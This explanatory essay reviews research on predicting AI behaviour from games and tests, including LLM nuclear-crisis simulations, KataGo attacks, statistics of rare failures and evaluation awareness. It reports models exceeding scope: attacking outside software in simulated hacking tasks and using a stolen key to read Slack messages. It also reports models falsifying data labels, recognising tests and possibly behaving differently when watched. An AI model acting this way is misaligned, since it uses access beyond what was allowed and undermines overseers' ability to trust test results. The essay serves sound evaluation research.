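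GPT-5.2's median score was 175 in crises without a fixed end and 900 in crises with a deadline. Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions. The middle half of Gemini's scores covered 338 points, so even a correct forecast of its median would often have been far from its actual choice.

GPT-5.2 seemed the most restrained of the three models in open-ended crises, but under a deadline it escalated as much as Claude. Claude's median score was more stable, but at 850 it was already so high that a deadline could raise it little.

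The outcome of a simulated crisis can differ from what the model chose. Two crises involving GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war after it had chosen 950 in one and 725 in the other, and a random accident in the simulation caused the final step each time. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war.

Claude never reached 1,000. The paper describes this limit as learned, because Gemini and GPT would both go that far. The accidents weaken this argument, since GPT-5.2 did not choose 1,000 in either case. The sample is also small. If each crisis had two sides and the models took part equally often, each model played 14 times, and never reaching 1,000 in 14 games is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

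The scenario's design may drive the escalation. Models that play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis may treat nuclear threats as the expected way to play, and a deadline gives a losing side a reason to gamble before time runs out. The accidents add escalation that no player chose. The scores are therefore poor estimates of how often these models would recommend escalation elsewhere. These problems do less to weaken the finding that GPT-5.2 played differently under a deadline. Even if the deadline made escalation the better choice, GPT-5.2's play without a deadline gave little indication of how it would play with one.

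### Learning from earlier games

The models in these studies could react to what happened earlier in a game. In one tournament match, Gemini identified its opponent's pattern of alternating between cooperation and defection, and defected in response. But Payne and Alloui-Cros gave the models no memory of earlier matches, so only the mix of players changed from phase to phase.

In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared people with self-evolving language agents to study whether players improve over repeated games. These agents try to use experience from earlier games to play better in later ones, for instance by saving lessons or rules. The games were Four in a Row, six-by-six Othello, and a puzzle in which the player places walls to trap a cat before it escapes from the board.

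Each game has an obvious move that is often bad. In Othello, beginners like to turn over as many pieces as possible, although this can leave them with fewer good moves later. The researchers measured how far players moved away from such habits. A solver, a limited search or a measure of the cat's escape routes gives each legal move a value V, which they convert into a share:

P(a) = exp(V(a)/τ) / Σ exp(V(a′)/τ),

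where the sum covers all the legal moves and τ controls how strongly differences in value count. The measure is the average of P(chosen move) − P(obvious move). Suppose there are three legal moves with values 1, 0 and 0, and τ = 1. Their shares are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. A player who chooses the best move instead of an obvious move worth 0 scores about 0.36, and one who makes the obvious move scores 0.

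A second measure looks only at positions where the obvious move is much worse than the best one, and counts how often the player finds something better. Both measures can reveal learning that a win rate would miss, such as when a beginner improves but still loses. They depend on how accurately the researchers' method values moves, which is less certain for a limited search than for a solver that can work out the game.

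People shifted fairly steadily from obvious moves to better ones, while the language agents' gains were noisy and often disappeared. A person's recent games therefore give some indication of how their play will develop, but a good game by an agent is weak evidence that its next game will be as good. Guo and colleagues conclude that current self-improvement methods have trouble turning experience into lasting changes in how an agent chooses its moves.

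## What game results say about other learned systems

People who study game-playing programs often want to learn about systems that do other work, such as language models that write code or handle a company's email. A weakness in a game program may suggest that other systems have weaknesses too, and a long run of successful tests may suggest that a system will behave well in use. Both inferences depend on how closely the game or test resembles the new situation.

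### Games as the easy case

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be one of the easiest places to build a robust system. Go programs far outplay people, and an attacker can make only legal moves. Resisting attacks and playing well are not fundamentally in conflict, because Go is already a contest, whereas a language model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones. The researchers also knew in advance that they had to stop the ring attack, which novices can easily learn to counter. But all three of their defences failed against newly trained attackers. They conclude that high average skill and simple defences will probably not be enough to make systems in other fields robust.

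This is a good reason not to treat skill as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show how often any other system will fail. A Go program is also harder to defend in some ways, because the attackers could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they could pay for the computing, whereas a company that runs a language model on its own servers can block suspicious users and change the model after an attack.

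The suspected cause of KataGo's weakness, self-play, is also a reason to doubt that other learned systems share it. If self-play is the cause, a system with broader training might not have such narrow gaps. Language models learn from text by many people, and their developers can add attacks to the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers some support for this view. OpenAI trained Astra, its leading model, against automated attackers and then tested it against others kept out of the training. Astra resisted these better than earlier models did. It also resisted 99.79% of attempts at indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, up from 96.23%.

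Even a small failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9979^1000, or about 88%. A harder test, like the one KataGo's defences failed, would use an attacker trained against the finished model.

One could also argue that such weaknesses exist but don't matter in ordinary use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a deliberate search for bad behaviour can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss failures if it looks in the wrong place or stops too early. How much a deliberately set up worst case matters depends on how often it comes up and who is using the system.

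### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A system that fails three times in 1,000 on average would have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

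The bound holds only for situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose a program fails in one ordinary game in a million. Someone who plays it ten times a day for 70 years has about a 23% chance of ever seeing the failure, while an opponent who knows how to steer into it can produce it every time. If a share s of all games are against such opponents, who succeed with probability q, and the other games fail at rate r, the overall failure rate is

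sq + (1 − s)r.

If the ordinary failure rate r is one in a million, the failure rate against an informed opponent q is 0.9, and one game in 1,000 is against such an opponent, the overall rate is about 0.09%, roughly 900 times the ordinary rate. A planted worst case therefore shows what an informed attacker can do, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary users will experience.

The trials also have to be independent. Anthropic tested its model Claude Haiku 4.5 for extreme behaviour such as blackmail, using many similar variants of three core scenarios, according to its report (quoted in Willison, 2025). If all the variants of a scenario produced the same result, 1,000 clean runs would amount to three trials, and the upper bound would be 63% instead of 0.3%.

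Two tests of Astra show that a model with no failures in one set of situations can still fail in another. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The system card reports that Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Everything it attacked was simulated.

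### Estimating rare failures from a sample

Language models process billions of queries a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen thousands of times daily. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether the query caused a failure. A model may refuse a query almost every time and still give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries.

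Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries. Suppose Q(100) is 10^−6 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line each tenfold increase in n shrinks it by a third. Q(10,000) is then about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and Q(100,000) is about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. In this example, a developer whose worst query in 1,000 fails once in 10,000 tries should expect the worst query in 100,000 to fail about once in 60 tries.

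To test the method, the researchers used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to respond with harmful instructions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast this probability for the worst query among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

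In a second experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, for example to act as a health assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. But a model may behave differently when it can act freely than when it picks from two options.

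Failures can also be likely overall when no single query is dangerous. If queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_n, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

For a million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and their experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the model. The method extrapolates from a sample, so it can't forecast a kind of situation that the sample lacks. For example, a sample of ordinary Go games may contain no large rings. Jones and colleagues suggest considering such forecasts alongside the results of deliberate searches, because the two methods rely on different assumptions.

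### A second model that predicts success

Users cannot predict from even a precise failure rate whether a system will fail in a particular case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes training a second model to predict where the first will succeed. Its example is six hypothetical self-driving systems, A to F, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. System A's success depends mainly on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. Success depends on both for C and D, and follows no simple pattern for E and F.

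For system A, the second model could be as simple as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − βw)),

where w measures how winding the road is, and α and β come from past trips. In an extreme case, A would always succeed on the straightest 62.5% of trips and always fail on the rest. Passengers who took it only on the straighter roads would never have a failure. If F failed at random, its passengers could not lower their risk by choosing their trips. The paper argues that developers should give predictability priority over performance, and that people should use systems only in conditions where they are predictably safe.

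The second model makes its forecast before the first one runs, and it doesn't have to rely on the first model's confidence. That would be useful in cases like CoinRun, where the agent's uncertainty was a poor sign that it was about to miss the coin. But the second model also learns from past cases. Unless someone had already found the attack or happened to include positions with rings, a model trained on KataGo's games could not have learned that rings are dangerous. The proposal should therefore work best where people already know which conditions matter and can measure them, as with fog.

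### Seven models and 200,000 decisions

Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well one can forecast language models from a few observations. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in scenarios from game theory. Their method observes a model in 5 to 10 scenarios and then predicts its behaviour in others. They measured its accuracy with

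R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is what the model did, ŷ is the forecast and ȳ is the average. A forecaster who always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The method scored 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best. At 0.51, the typical error is about 30% smaller than the error from guessing the average, and at 0.70 it is about 45% smaller.

This is a useful result for so few observations, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Za and colleagues conclude that such tests can help assess a model's risks before its release. But the scenarios were all strategic games, so the result does not show how well the method would predict a model's behaviour at work.

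The model families differed markedly in how they forgave and exploited other players in repeated games. They also responded in opposite ways to an instruction to be rational, so a developer who tests it on one family could get the reverse effect in another.

The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves, even though they had also seemed to favour copies. This makes sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma because, with the payoffs given earlier, cooperating brings 3 points and defecting brings 1 if the other player will do whatever you do. To predict a model's choice, an observer therefore needs to know the model's estimate of how closely its partner's choices will match its own, rather than whether the partner is a copy.

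### Instructions, tools and updates

Language models differ from game programs in several ways that make it hard to predict the behaviour of one from the other. One is that a single sentence can change what a language model does, as the tests with reworded games showed, whereas KataGo can't be made safer by telling it to watch for rings. In AISI's hacking challenges, Astra's out-of-scope behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. Because instructions can affect behaviour this much, a test result may not hold under different ones.

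Tools widen the range of possible failures. KataGo can only place a stone or pass, so the worst it can do is lose the game. A language model with access to a company's computers can do harmful things that nobody thought to test for. To look for this, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission.

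These counts are less certain than the result of a Go game because they depend on what the monitor flags as a failure. The totals also don't show differences between types of behaviour. For example, Astra was flagged less often overall but more often for searching for login credentials.

Updates can make a test result out of date. In Apollo's research task, Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, about 200 times Astra's rate, so Sol's record would have been a very poor forecast of Astra's. By contrast, a frozen KataGo network keeps the same weaknesses for as long as people use it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 language models from seven developers in 38 games. The models' competitive play was more alike than their cooperation, which differed between developers and between generations. The researchers designed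 the games so that others can repeat them on new models and track such changes.

### Models that recognise a test

KataGo receives the same kind of board position in a test as in any other game, so testing alone should not change how it plays. A language model may infer from a situation's artificial appearance that it is being tested. It might then behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness.

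*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability directly by showing 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asking which were tests. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts with tools. The two studies used different records and questions, so the difference in their scores does not measure how awareness changed between the two years.

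The comparison between models is also less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the answers accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores for real uses. Every judge found records of Claude's work the most like real use. Using the same set of questions for all models, instead of the best set for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. These effects can change the ranking, but they are too small to explain why all 12 models did much better than chance.

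A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested unless asked. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit, assuming that the models answer honestly. Researchers also count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, which gives a lower limit because a model may notice without mentioning it. The table shows these counts from the system card and from earlier work that Li and colleagues cite.

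| Model | Situation | Runs that mention being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Apollo's tests for scheming | up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | start to end of training | 20% → 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
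| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

Astra mentioned a test far less often in OpenAI's simulated work than in Apollo's tests, but still more than ten times as often as models had in the original tasks. To check whether this explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring only to the extent that the models mention what they notice in their reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less in its reasoning than Sol does.

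*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) shows how large the gap between noticing a test and mentioning it can be. The researchers looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that would separate test prompts from real conversations. In each model, the best layer separated them with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts gave no sign of awareness that it was being tested, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers showed awareness. Artificially strengthening the pattern made some models mention being tested more often, so it has some influence on what they write. But the real prompts came from everyday chats and the test prompts from an honesty test, so the pattern may partly reflect differences in topic or style.

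Different measures can also give conflicting results about whether models are becoming more aware of being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Opus 4.8 also mentioned being tested more often than recent models, but data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite trend. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong.

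Some evaluators now decline to draw conclusions from such tests. Anthropic withheld the full blackmail test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model showed clear signs of awareness that it was being tested in all three scenarios. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that refused to assess a leading model for a similar reason. Apollo judged that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing. The 20,000 runs without a false label would normally put the failure rate below 0.015%. If Astra recognised many of them as tests, that bound may not apply when it believes the work is real.

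Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's hacking challenges, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded they were fake, the 12% would overstate the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had taken out-of-scope actions after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much this belief affects Astra's behavior.
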